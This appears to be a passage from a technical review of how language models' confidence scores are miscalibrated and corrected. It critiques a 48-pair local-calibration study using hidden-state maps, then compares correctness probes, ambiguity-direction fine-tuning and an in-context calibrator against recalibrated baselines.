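The study covers 12 base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, three each from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model ran on four datasets, giving 48 model-dataset pairs. Three are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) and MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. On these tests, the confidence is the probability the model assigns to its top option, and the outcome is whether that option is correct.

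The fourth dataset, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot responses and records which one a person preferred. The language model acts as a judge. The score is the probability it gives that the person preferred the first response, and the outcome is 1 if they did. The order of the responses is random.

The datasets range from about 12,000 examples (MMLU-Pro) to 193,000 (MedMCQA), with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Training one map on about 70,000 examples took around 40 minutes on a single GPU.

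Each map divides the test examples into three regions. The overconfident region contains examples with an estimated error below −0.05, the underconfident region contains those above +0.05, and the rest count as well calibrated. The main measure, the gap, is the smECE of the worse miscalibrated region minus the smECE of the whole test set. If a model is equally overconfident everywhere, the gap is zero, however large the error.

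### Which pairs had a badly calibrated region

The table gives the gap for every pair, averaged over random resamples of the test set.

| Model | HH-RLHF | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.101 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
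| Ministral 3 14B | 0.118 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.015 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.067 | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

In 18 of the 48 pairs, the gap was at least 0.06. The gap depended more on the combination of model and dataset than on either alone. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral had a gap of 0.118 on HH-RLHF and 0.010 on MMLU, while the 8-billion-parameter Ministral had a gap of 0.003 on HH-RLHF and 0.081 on MMLU. On MedMCQA, all three Llama models had gaps above 0.06 and all three Qwen3 models had practically none.

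Some of the large gaps are based on very few examples. Gemma 3 1B has the fourth-largest gap in the table, 0.110 on MMLU-Pro, but its worst region contains roughly eight questions, or 0.7% of a test set of about 1,200. The gap of 0.124 for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU is much more convincing, because its 95% interval runs from 0.113 to 0.136 and the region covers 41% of the test questions.

The researchers report that the worst region holds 41% of the test examples on average across the 18 pairs. But the sizes they list for each pair average 26%, and in three pairs the region holds less than 5%. Most of the regions are still too large to dismiss as outliers.

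A gap also gives a rough minimum for the gain from correcting a region. A region's squared smECE cannot exceed its calibration loss, so correcting the worst region for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU would lower the Brier score of the raw confidences by at least $0.41 \times 0.124^2 \approx 0.006$. The true figure is probably higher, because the region's smECE is the gap plus the overall smECE. But a confidence-only method might also achieve part of this gain over the raw confidences.

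### Raw hidden states against the learned arrangement

To check whether the training was necessary, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also averaged residuals over neighbours in the model's raw hidden-state space. They kept everything else the same and chose the bandwidth again by the corrected Brier score. They found a positive gap in 58% of the pairs with the raw space and in 80% with the learned map.

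The maps from raw hidden states varied little and were mostly negative, so they showed little beyond the model's general overconfidence. This is probably because most of a raw hidden state's thousands of dimensions are unrelated to whether the confidence is right, so neighbours often have opposite errors that cancel out.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the raw version, because a map that varies little rarely crosses the ±0.05 thresholds, leaving no region to score. It also omits intermediate options, such as compressing the hidden states before averaging, as Lin and colleagues did with their code embeddings. Still, it shows that similarity in a model's own hidden-state space poorly predicts similarity in calibration.

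For Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro, the researchers plotted the raw hidden states and the learned space in two dimensions. The raw hidden states clustered by subject. In the learned space, examples separated mainly by estimated error, and each region mixed many subjects. This is consistent with Fedorova and colleagues' finding that topics miss much of the variation in calibration. However, a map that mainly separated high confidences from low ones would also mix the subjects, and the plots, which are coloured by subject and estimated error, do not show confidence.

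### The correction against confidence-only methods

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling, fitted on the training examples, served as controls. Both improved smECE on the whole test set. Their results within the regions were less consistent, and they often made the well-calibrated region worse. The learned correction reduced smECE in the overconfident and underconfident regions without making the well-calibrated one worse. These results combine all 12 models.

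A confidence-only method cannot avoid some harm to well-calibrated examples. Suppose half the answers at confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. The best single correction lowers them all to 0.7. This raises the first half's calibration error from 0 to 0.1, lowers the second half's from 0.2 to 0.1, and improves the Brier score by 0.01. The correction is worth making, but a chart of the well-calibrated region alone would show only the harm. Almost any change will look harmful there, because the region consists of examples whose raw confidence already seemed right.

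The regions also favour the learned correction because the same map defines the regions and supplies the correction. This does not create false errors, since the map never uses the test labels, but it limits the regional comparison to errors that this map can detect. Regions defined by a second method, or by metadata such as the subject, would have been a more neutral test.

Over a whole test set, neither smECE nor ECE reflects grouping loss, so only the Brier score would show how much the map adds. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the Brier score to choose settings and to compare raw confidences between regions, but they used smECE to compare the corrected confidences.

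Isotonic regression is the more informative of the two controls because temperature scaling can only move probabilities towards or away from 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling has no bias term. If a judge on HH-RLHF gives the first response 0.6 on average, although people prefer it half the time, no temperature can shift all the scores down.

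On the multiple-choice tests, the study appears to have applied the temperature to the top option's probability alone. A temperature of 2 then raises a top probability of 0.30 to 0.40, even if the model was already overconfident at 0.30. The same temperature would have lowered the top probability if applied to the whole list of options.

### Plain overconfidence can look like hidden structure

The study ties the benefit of local correction mainly to the map's spread, meaning the standard deviation of its estimated errors. Across the pairs, the learned correction's advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region grew with the spread. This is expected if the maps are accurate, because a map with more spread contains larger errors to correct. But spread also includes variation between confidence levels, which a confidence-only method can fix.

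HH-RLHF makes the problem easy to see. Imagine a judge that is simply too sure of itself, with three equally common scores:

| Score for the first response | How often people prefer it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

The judge is overconfident at both 0.9 and 0.1. At 0.1, it gives the second response a probability of 0.9, but people prefer that response only 70% of the time. An accurate map would label the examples at 0.9 overconfident but those at 0.1 underconfident, because the labels come from scoring the first response instead of the one the judge chose.

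The map's spread would be 0.16. The calibration error would be 0.2 in each miscalibrated region and 0.133 overall, a gap of 0.067, which is large enough for this case to count among the 18 pairs. But examples with the same score all have the same error here, so a single temperature of about 2.6 would correct the miscalibration in every region.

The same objection applies, less strongly, to the multiple-choice tests. In the earlier example with four equally large groups of answers at confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, a map that separated only the two confidence levels would have a region with a gap of 0.1.

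Comparing the learned correction with isotonic regression can distinguish the two explanations, because isotonic regression would remove plain overconfidence from both regions at once. If the maps had found only plain overconfidence, the learned correction would have had little or no advantage. Its advantage was largest where the maps were widest, and the maps for the Qwen3 models on HH-RLHF were among the widest. The reliability diagrams for Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF also suggest that the error depends on more than the score. If it depended only on the score, each region's curve would follow the overall curve. The overall curve showed only moderate miscalibration, while the two regions had much larger errors in opposite directions, and examples with similar scores fell into different regions. So it seems that a confidence-only method cannot correct at least some of the error on HH-RLHF.

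It would be better to measure this directly, by fitting isotonic regression first and training the map on the residuals. Any spread in the map would then have to come from noise or from differences between answers with equal confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a similar separation by sorting answers by confidence before looking for regions.

### Shuffled labels

A map with real spread may also be fitting noise. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that searching through many candidate groups can produce unstable groups and exaggerated effects, and learning the map is such a search. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore shuffled the training and validation labels, repeated the whole procedure and measured the gap on the true test labels. They did this 20 times for each of six pairs with moderate or high spread. They also trained maps for the same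 pairs on the true labels, using several random starting points (seeds).

| Dataset and model | Spread, true → shuffled labels | Gap, true → shuffled labels | Correlation between seeds | Same sign between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 14B | 0.173 → 0.052 | 0.117 → 0.000 | 0.87 | 79% |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 3B | 0.126 → 0.071 | 0.049 → 0.000 | 0.84 | 86% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.154 → 0.092 | 0.083 → 0.040 | 0.95 | 86% |
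| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 8B | 0.199 → 0.174 | 0.135 → 0.063 | 0.96 | 83% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.151 | 0.124 → 0.025 | 0.98 | 91% |
| MedMCQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.137 → 0.028 | 0.084 → 0.000 | 0.81 | 82% |

Spread and gap were both larger with the true labels than with shuffled ones in every case. But for Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, the spread was 0.199 with the true labels and still 0.174 with shuffled ones. Taken at face value, a spread of 0.199 means that a perfect correction would lower the raw Brier score by at least 0.04. The same reasoning gives a reduction of at least 0.03 for the shuffled map, although its labels have nothing to do with the questions. Spread alone is therefore not a reliable sign that local correction will help.

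The researchers attribute the spread under shuffling to random fluctuations that local averaging amplified. There is another possible cause. After shuffling, the expected label is the same for every input, namely the average label $\bar y$. The expected residual is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y_{\text{shuffled}} - f(x)\,] = \bar y - f(x),$$

which is not flat. It is negative where confidence is high and positive where it is low, and its standard deviation equals that of the confidences. A map trained on shuffled labels can thus have a large spread without fitting any noise, just by learning how confident the model is.

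The gaps support this explanation. For Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, the shuffled gap averaged 0.063, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 over the 20 repetitions. If the shuffled maps were pure noise, they would pick out more or less random regions, whose calibration on the true test labels would be close to the overall figure. The maps must have picked out similar regions each time, probably those of high and low confidence. In the example of the overconfident judge, a map trained on shuffled labels would pick out the scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and produce a gap of 0.067.

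The validation results from the shuffled runs count against it. The corrected Brier score stayed near its starting value, whereas a map that learned $\bar y - f(x)$ should have improved the score. The score could still have stayed there if the untrained network's first map already reflected confidence, which is possible because the hidden state determines the answer probabilities.

If this explanation is right, dividing the examples by confidence alone accounts for almost half of Qwen3 8B's gap on HH-RLHF but only about a fifth of Llama 3.2 3B's gap on MMLU, and other differences account for the rest. The three pairs with no gap under shuffling look cleaner but are not conclusive, because a judge whose scores all lie close to 0.5 will have a narrow map under shuffling and may just be underconfident. For example, if people prefer the first response 70% of the time at a score of 0.55 and 30%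 at 0.45, a temperature of about 0.24 corrects both scores.

A more suitable test would shuffle labels only among examples with nearly the same confidence. This would leave the reliability diagram intact and remove only the differences that a confidence-only method cannot detect. If the real map still had a larger gap than the shuffled maps, the excess would be evidence of hidden structure.

### Seeds and thresholds

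Maps trained from different seeds were similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98, but the estimated error changed sign from one map to another for 9% to 21% of the test examples, presumably mostly because those estimates were near zero. The agreement between seeds shows that training is stable, but a map that only tracked confidence would be just as stable. The count of 18 pairs also depends on how the gap is measured. For example, the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral on HH-RLHF was 0.049 in the shuffling check, 0.060 in the resampled estimate and 0.07 on average over seeds.

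The conclusions also did not depend much on the ±0.05 thresholds. The table summarises the pairs with a gap above 0.06 at each threshold.

| Threshold | Pairs | Median smECE gap | Median Brier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.083 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 0.111 | 0.025 |

The last column gives the Brier gap, which is the Brier score of the worst region minus that of the whole test set. This gap is positive at every threshold, but its correlation with the smECE gap across all pairs and thresholds is only 0.26. A region can have a high Brier score simply because its irreducible loss is high, so the Brier gap is a weak indicator of miscalibration.

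### Model size

In several model families, the spread of the map increased with model size. On HH-RLHF, for example, it rose from 0.154 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.199 for the largest, and from 0.126 to 0.173 for Ministral. The researchers suggest that larger models improve unevenly, so their confidence becomes accurate in some areas but stays wrong in others.

The gaps do not show the same trend. The four families and four datasets give 16 sequences of three sizes, and the gap rises at both steps in only four of them. Random ordering would produce two or three. Perhaps larger models use a wider range of confidences, which would widen the map even if all the error depended on confidence. The data are too limited to settle this, with only three sizes per family and none above 14 billion parameters.

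The study also leaves out post-trained models, which most people use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models because their confidences cover more of the range from 0 to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training disrupts calibration, so the errors in post-trained models may be distributed differently. More of the error might be overconfidence shared across inputs, which would leave less for a local method to correct.

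### Tests that take confidence into account

*Hidden Heterogeneity* (Wagstaff and Dietterich, 2022) proposed an older measure of heterogeneity that comes closer to what a user would need, though for ordinary classifiers instead of language models. For each new input, the method collects the labelled examples to which the classifier gave similar probabilities and trains a small set of decision trees on them. The measure is how much the trees improve on the classifier's Brier score on those examples. The gains from local correction correlated with this measure, and local methods generally did better than global ones when there was enough labelled data.

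Comparing examples with similar probabilities removes most of the variation between confidence levels, but the measure still includes errors shared by all examples at the same confidence. If every answer at 0.9 has a 70% chance of being right, the trees will learn to predict 0.7 and lower the Brier score by 0.04, but a confidence-only method would do the same. Recalibrating the classifier before computing the measure would keep these shared errors out of it.

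*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* includes a test designed for confidences that a confidence-only method has already corrected. It takes answers to two different prompts, multiplies their residuals $r$ and $r'$, and weights the product by the similarity $k$ of the inputs. The average over all such pairs estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,r'\,k(x, x')\,\big].$$

In the earlier example with questions at confidence 0.7, the average residual is +0.2 for history and −0.2 for arithmetic. Let $k$ be 1 for two questions on the same topic and 0 otherwise. Half of all pairs share a topic, and their residuals have an average product of 0.04, so the result is 0.02. If $k$ depends only on the score, every pair counts equally and the result is zero.

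In simulations where errors cancelled out among inputs with the same score, the version of the test that used input features detected the errors, and the version that used only the score did not. When confidences were correctly calibrated, the feature version gave false alarms in 4.9% to 5.9% of runs, close to the intended 5%. A version that learned its own features gave them in 6.3%. Running such a test on the 48 pairs after isotonic regression would show which of them still had errors that depend on the input.

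As of December 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the 48-pair study or published a reply to it. On language models, the only other input-dependent method the study compares with the learned map is averaging over raw hidden states. A comparison with LoRe, the method of Luo and colleagues, would be especially useful because LoRe works within confidence bins.

The closest independent evidence also comes from *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, which measures what hidden states add for four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and science questions (ARC). Its baseline is stronger than isotonic regression because it uses the probabilities of all the options and which option the model chose. Hidden states clearly improved on this baseline in two of the eight comparisons, lowering the Brier score by 0.008 and 0.011. The other six were inconclusive. Which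 option the model chose could matter in the 48-pair study too. If a model is more often right when it picks "A" than when it picks "D" with the same confidence, a map built from hidden states can learn the difference, but so can a much simpler correction that uses only the chosen letter and the confidence.

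## Predicting correctness directly from hidden states

A correctness probe predicts from hidden states whether an answer is correct, without using the original confidence, whereas a local correction estimates how far off that confidence is. Like a local correction, a probe depends on the input, so it can assign different confidences to two answers with the same original score if their hidden states differ. Probes therefore need to be compared with the same recalibrated baseline as local corrections, but many studies of probes omit it.

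### How a probe relates to a correction

To train a probe, researchers run a model on questions with known answers and save a hidden state $z_i$ for each answer. They then fit a small classifier $g$ to the outcomes $y_i$, for example by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(z_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

This is the Brier score on the training answers. With unlimited data and a flexible classifier, $g(z)$ becomes the share of correct answers among those with hidden state $z$. Residual regression, which predicts $y_i - f_i$ instead, would give the same final confidence if the hidden state determines the old score $f$.

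With limited data, a probe starts at a disadvantage to a local correction because it first has to recover the information in the original confidence score. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct and its recalibrated confidences have a Brier score of 0.17. A local correction that has learned nothing leaves the Brier score at 0.17, while a probe that has learned nothing gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, for a Brier score of 0.21. The disadvantage is small if the original confidence score contained little information about correctness.

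### A probe trained alongside the model

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on answers that a model produced during its own reinforcement learning. During this training, the model attempts each maths problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the updates make successful attempts more likely. The checked attempts also serve as labelled data for a probe, so no extra data needs to be collected or labelled.

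Their method, CoCal, gives the probe the final layer's hidden state at the answer's last token and the average hidden state over the whole answer. For Qwen3-8B, these total 8,192 numbers, which pass through a network with four hidden layers. The model made eight attempts at each of 256 problems in each of 120 training steps, or 245,760 attempts in all. Ni and colleagues saved the hidden states and later trained the probe on them in the order the model produced them. The probe never affects the language model and adds about 0.2 milliseconds per answer.

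They compared CoCal with four scores that need no training and with two methods, RLCR and DCPO, that reward the model during reinforcement learning for stating accurate confidences. They also trained an identical probe on the same number of new answers from the finished model. The table shows averages over five maths tests. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

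| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60.2 | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| P(True) | 63.8 | 0.343 | 0.859 |
| Average token probability | 63.8 | 0.172 | 0.843 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 63.8 | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| RLCR | 53.9 | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8 | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| Probe trained afterwards | 63.8 | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| CoCal | 63.8 | 0.096 | 0.896 |

CoCal had the lowest ECE, and unlike RLCR and DCPO it did not reduce accuracy. But Ni and colleagues did not recalibrate the four training-free scores, so comparing ECE favours the trained methods. AUROC is a fairer comparison because order-preserving recalibration does not change it. On AUROC, CoCal clearly beat token probabilities and P(True) but not agreement among ten answers. CoCal's main advantage over agreement is speed, since agreement takes almost nine times as long to compute.

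The comparison between the two probes is less clear than the averages suggest. On any test, ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. That difference averages 0.099 for the probe trained afterwards and 0.060 for CoCal, a larger gap than in ECE. A few labels from each test would probably have removed much of CoCal's calibration advantage. Ni and colleagues suggest that answers from early in training, which contain more mistakes, help reduce overconfidence.

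CoCal's advantage in AUROC comes entirely from one test, MATH500, where it scored 0.912 against 0.754. On the other four, the probe trained afterwards did slightly better on average (0.902 against 0.893). MATH500 deserves more weight because it has 500 problems and the others have 30 to 45 each, but one test is weak evidence that training alongside the model improves a probe. The reduction in computation is more certain, since sampling new answers for the later probe took 14 hours on one GPU.

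### Probes against recalibrated scores

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) include the missing baseline in an appendix to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They applied Platt scaling to a linear probe, a small neural-network probe, and four scores computed from a model's outputs.

| Confidence | ECE, raw → Platt | Brier, raw → Platt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 → 0.072 | 0.198 → 0.184 |
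| Neural-network probe | 0.125 → 0.039 | 0.202 → 0.196 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.130 → 0.037 | 0.222 → 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 → 0.025 | 0.663 → 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 → 0.020 | 0.235 → 0.198 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 → 0.016 | 0.255 → 0.187 |

The probes did best before Platt scaling. After scaling, all four output-based scores had a lower ECE than either probe, apart from a near tie between agreement and the neural-network probe. Entropy improved the most, probably because using it directly as a confidence gives high values when the model is unsure, which Platt scaling can reverse with a negative slope.

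The linear probe had the highest ECE but the lowest Brier score, which is possible because ECE does not reflect grouping loss. The probe's calibration loss is at least 0.005, the square of its ECE, so a better-fitting calibration curve could lower its Brier score to 0.179 or less. The same calculation barely lowers the Brier score of computed confidence, which is 0.187. The probe therefore seems to contain slightly more information about correctness, although Platt scaling left it less well calibrated. The actual difference in Brier score, 0.003, is too small to show that either method is better.

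The appendix also shows how a pooled fit can hide errors on individual datasets. For the output-based scores of three commercial models, a calibrator fitted to all the datasets together lowered overall ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A trained correctness predictor had the same problem, with an ECE of 0.093 overall and 0.171 within datasets. Some of the predictor's within-dataset ECE is noise, because its 536 test answers came from seven datasets. With about 77 answers per dataset and 15 bins, even perfectly calibrated confidences could have an ECE of around 0.1.

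ECE can also make a weak hidden-state method look excellent. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their own answers from 0 to 9. Their method, EAGLE, computes logits for the ten ratings from several late layers, averages them across layers and uses the expected rating as the confidence. It needs no trained probe, but they tuned its settings on separate questions.

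Across four models, EAGLE's average ECE was 0.031 to 0.140, compared with 0.090 to 0.198 for the best unrecalibrated baseline. AUROC improved much less, by 0.011 to 0.070. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, EAGLE's confidences matched the model's overall accuracy (ECE 0.004) but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.551).

### Keeping the old score as an input

A probe can also use the model's raw confidence as an input. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) combined it with hidden-state features to predict whether a model's call to a software tool was correct. They converted the hidden states at each layer into text and measured how similar that text was to the final output, reasoning that an output that took shape gradually may be more reliable than one that appeared only in the last few layers. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision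 trees, on these similarities and the raw confidence, using 1,500 labelled calls.

The baseline was the same raw confidence, recalibrated with a smoothed version of histogram binning. To measure how useful each method is for decisions, the researchers gave 1 point for a correct call, 0 for no call and a penalty for a wrong one. The table shows this utility averaged over a wide range of penalties.

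| Model | smECE, recalibrated → MICE | Utility, recalibrated → MICE | Utility of MICE on unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.039 → 0.040 | 0.118 → 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 → 0.032 | 0.063 → 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.027 → 0.041 | 0.057 → 0.095 | 0.049 |

MICE did not reduce calibration error, but it led to better decisions for all three models. The better decisions are stronger evidence for using hidden states than a low ECE relative to raw scores.

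None of these studies compares a probe with a local correction of the same score, so they don't show which is better. MICE suggests that choosing between them may be unnecessary, because a classifier that receives both the old score and the hidden-state features can use the score where it is informative and depart from it elsewhere. With few labels, it would make sense to start from the recalibrated score and adjust it using the hidden states.

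### Fine-tuning along directions for ambiguity

Hidden states can also guide changes to the model itself. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) started from the idea that a model should be less confident when a question has several readings. They collected pairs of sentences such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other", where the second removes the ambiguity. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, they subtracted the hidden states of the clear sentences from those of the ambiguous ones and averaged the differences to get a direction.

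They first tried steering, which adds such a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, but it improved calibration only sporadically. Their main method, DART, fine-tunes the model on questions with known answers. Let $h_0$ be a hidden state before fine-tuning, $h$ the same state afterwards, and $P$ the projection onto the ambiguity directions. The loss for one question is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I-P)(h-h_0)\rVert^2,$$

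where $\ell_{\text{answer}}$ is the cross-entropy of the correct answer and $\lambda$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. The second term penalises changes to the hidden state outside the ambiguity directions. The weighting also reduces the pressure to become still more confident in answers that the model already favours, which could improve calibration by itself. Repeating the training with random directions controls for this.

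The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous. Utility here compares decisions based on the confidences with those of an oracle that knows which answers are correct.

| Method | smECE | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 |
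| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 92% of DART's reduction in smECE and almost all of its gain in utility. The ambiguity directions lowered smECE further than random directions did, but on this dataset they made practically no difference to decisions.

Nikas and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration (a more flexible relative of Platt scaling) to every version of the model. Recalibration greatly reduced the original model's calibration error, so DART's advantage in smECE came largely from reducing overconfidence, which a confidence-only method could also do. When confidence came from token probabilities, DART and ordinary fine-tuning often kept their gain in utility over the original model after recalibration. Steering kept its gain for only one of the seven models tested, the 70B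 model.

This is stronger evidence for fine-tuning than for the ambiguity directions. The significance tests after recalibration compare each method with the original model, not DART with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also caution that DART's success does not show that they found representations of ambiguity itself.

### Tasks unlike the training data

A probe learns which hidden states went with correct answers in its training data, and that relationship may not hold on other data. Ni and colleagues tested their maths-trained probes on five sets of factual questions. The table shows results for versions of the two probes trained on a different target, which is described below.

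| Method | ECE, maths → factual | AUROC, maths → factual |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.343 → 0.531 | 0.859 → 0.694 |
| Average token probability | 0.172 → 0.559 | 0.843 → 0.717 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 → 0.322 | 0.904 → 0.739 |
| Probe trained afterwards | 0.120 → 0.176 | 0.876 → 0.651 |
| CoCal | 0.103 → 0.104 | 0.884 → 0.725 |

CoCal's average ECE hardly changed, while the training-free scores became extremely overconfident. But CoCal's AUROC fell about as much as those of P(True) and agreement, which suggests that factual answers were harder to rank in general. Its lead over token probability shrank from 0.041 to 0.008. The AUROC of the probe trained afterwards fell the most, ending below those of all three training-free scores. This test therefore supports training alongside the model more strongly than the maths results do.

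Labels from the new task could again remove most of the ECE gap. Agreement had an average ECE of 0.322 on the factual questions, of which 0.316 was the difference between average confidence and accuracy. CoCal's real benefit, like that of adaptive temperature scaling, was avoiding this overconfidence without those labels.

The training target may have helped. In these versions, a wrong answer has a target of 0, and a correct answer has a target equal to the share of the eight attempts that were correct. If six of eight attempts are correct and the probe cannot tell the correct ones from the wrong ones, its best prediction is $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$, although 75% of the answers are right. The target therefore pushes confidence down, which is useful when a new task is harder than expected. It did harm on one of the easier maths tests, where average confidence was 0.68 but accuracy was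 86%.

Probes that used only the question transferred worse. Their ECE rose from 0.124 on maths to 0.268 on factual questions, and their AUROC fell from 0.785 to 0.650. They estimate confidence before the model has written anything, which saves a great deal of time, but they cannot distinguish good and bad answers to the same question.

Changes to the model reduced probe performance less than changes of task did. When Ni and colleagues applied a CoCal probe from one stage of reinforcement learning to the model at another stage, AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893. Probes transferred less consistently to later versions of the RLCR model, which had learned to write separate reasoning about its uncertainty.

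Subramani and colleagues also tested MICE on tools missing from its training data. The random forest's utility fell by 0.031 to 0.048. For two of the three models, it dropped below the utility of the recalibrated score, although the recalibrated score had labels from every tool. The utility of a logistic regression on the same features fell by only about 0.01. The regression had done worse than the forest on familiar tools, so some of the forest's advantage there probably came from patterns specific to those tools.

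### Using earlier labels instead of hidden states

A few labels from the new task may be more useful than hidden states. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) present CalibFormer, a calibrator for prompts that contain several labelled examples before the question to classify. It uses the model's predictions on those examples to estimate how reliable the model's next prediction is.

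At each position, CalibFormer receives five numbers: the model's two highest label probabilities, whether its previous prediction was correct, the probability it gave to the previous correct label, and the squared error of that probability. A small transformer turns the sequence into a confidence for the final prediction. CalibFormer does not use hidden states or the text. Two predictions with the same probability can get different confidences if the model did well on the examples in one prompt and badly on those in the other, so each prompt acts as a region with its own correction.

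Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks without further training. The table shows smECE when the prompt's examples were chosen at random. The temperature column gives the result for the better of two ways of fitting a temperature to those examples.

| Model | Raw | One temperature per prompt | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
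| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

CalibFormer had the lowest average error for every model, but a single temperature achieved 55% to 90% of its improvement. In a separate comparison, isotonic regression had an average smECE of 0.111, compared with 0.054 for CalibFormer. This is unsurprising because isotonic regression had only 5 to 15 labels to fit.

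CalibFormer got most of its useful information from the top probability and the record of earlier successes and failures. With only these inputs, its smECE was 0.055. Adding embeddings of the input text raised smECE to 0.085 and worsened the Brier score from 0.381 to 0.394. The calibrator had apparently learned which kinds of text went with errors in its ten training tasks, and those associations were misleading on new tasks. Shuffling the embedding dimensions differently for each prompt during training, so that the calibrator could compare texts but not memorise them, brought smECE down to 0.057.

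These were text embeddings, not the tested models' own hidden states, and Dhar and colleagues did not include a correctness probe. The experiment therefore shows that calibration error can be greatly reduced without hidden states when the prompt supplies labels, but hidden states could still reduce the error further. CalibFormer also works only for classification. For an open-ended question, a system usually has no series of similar, already graded answers, so a probe may be the only one of the two methods it can use.
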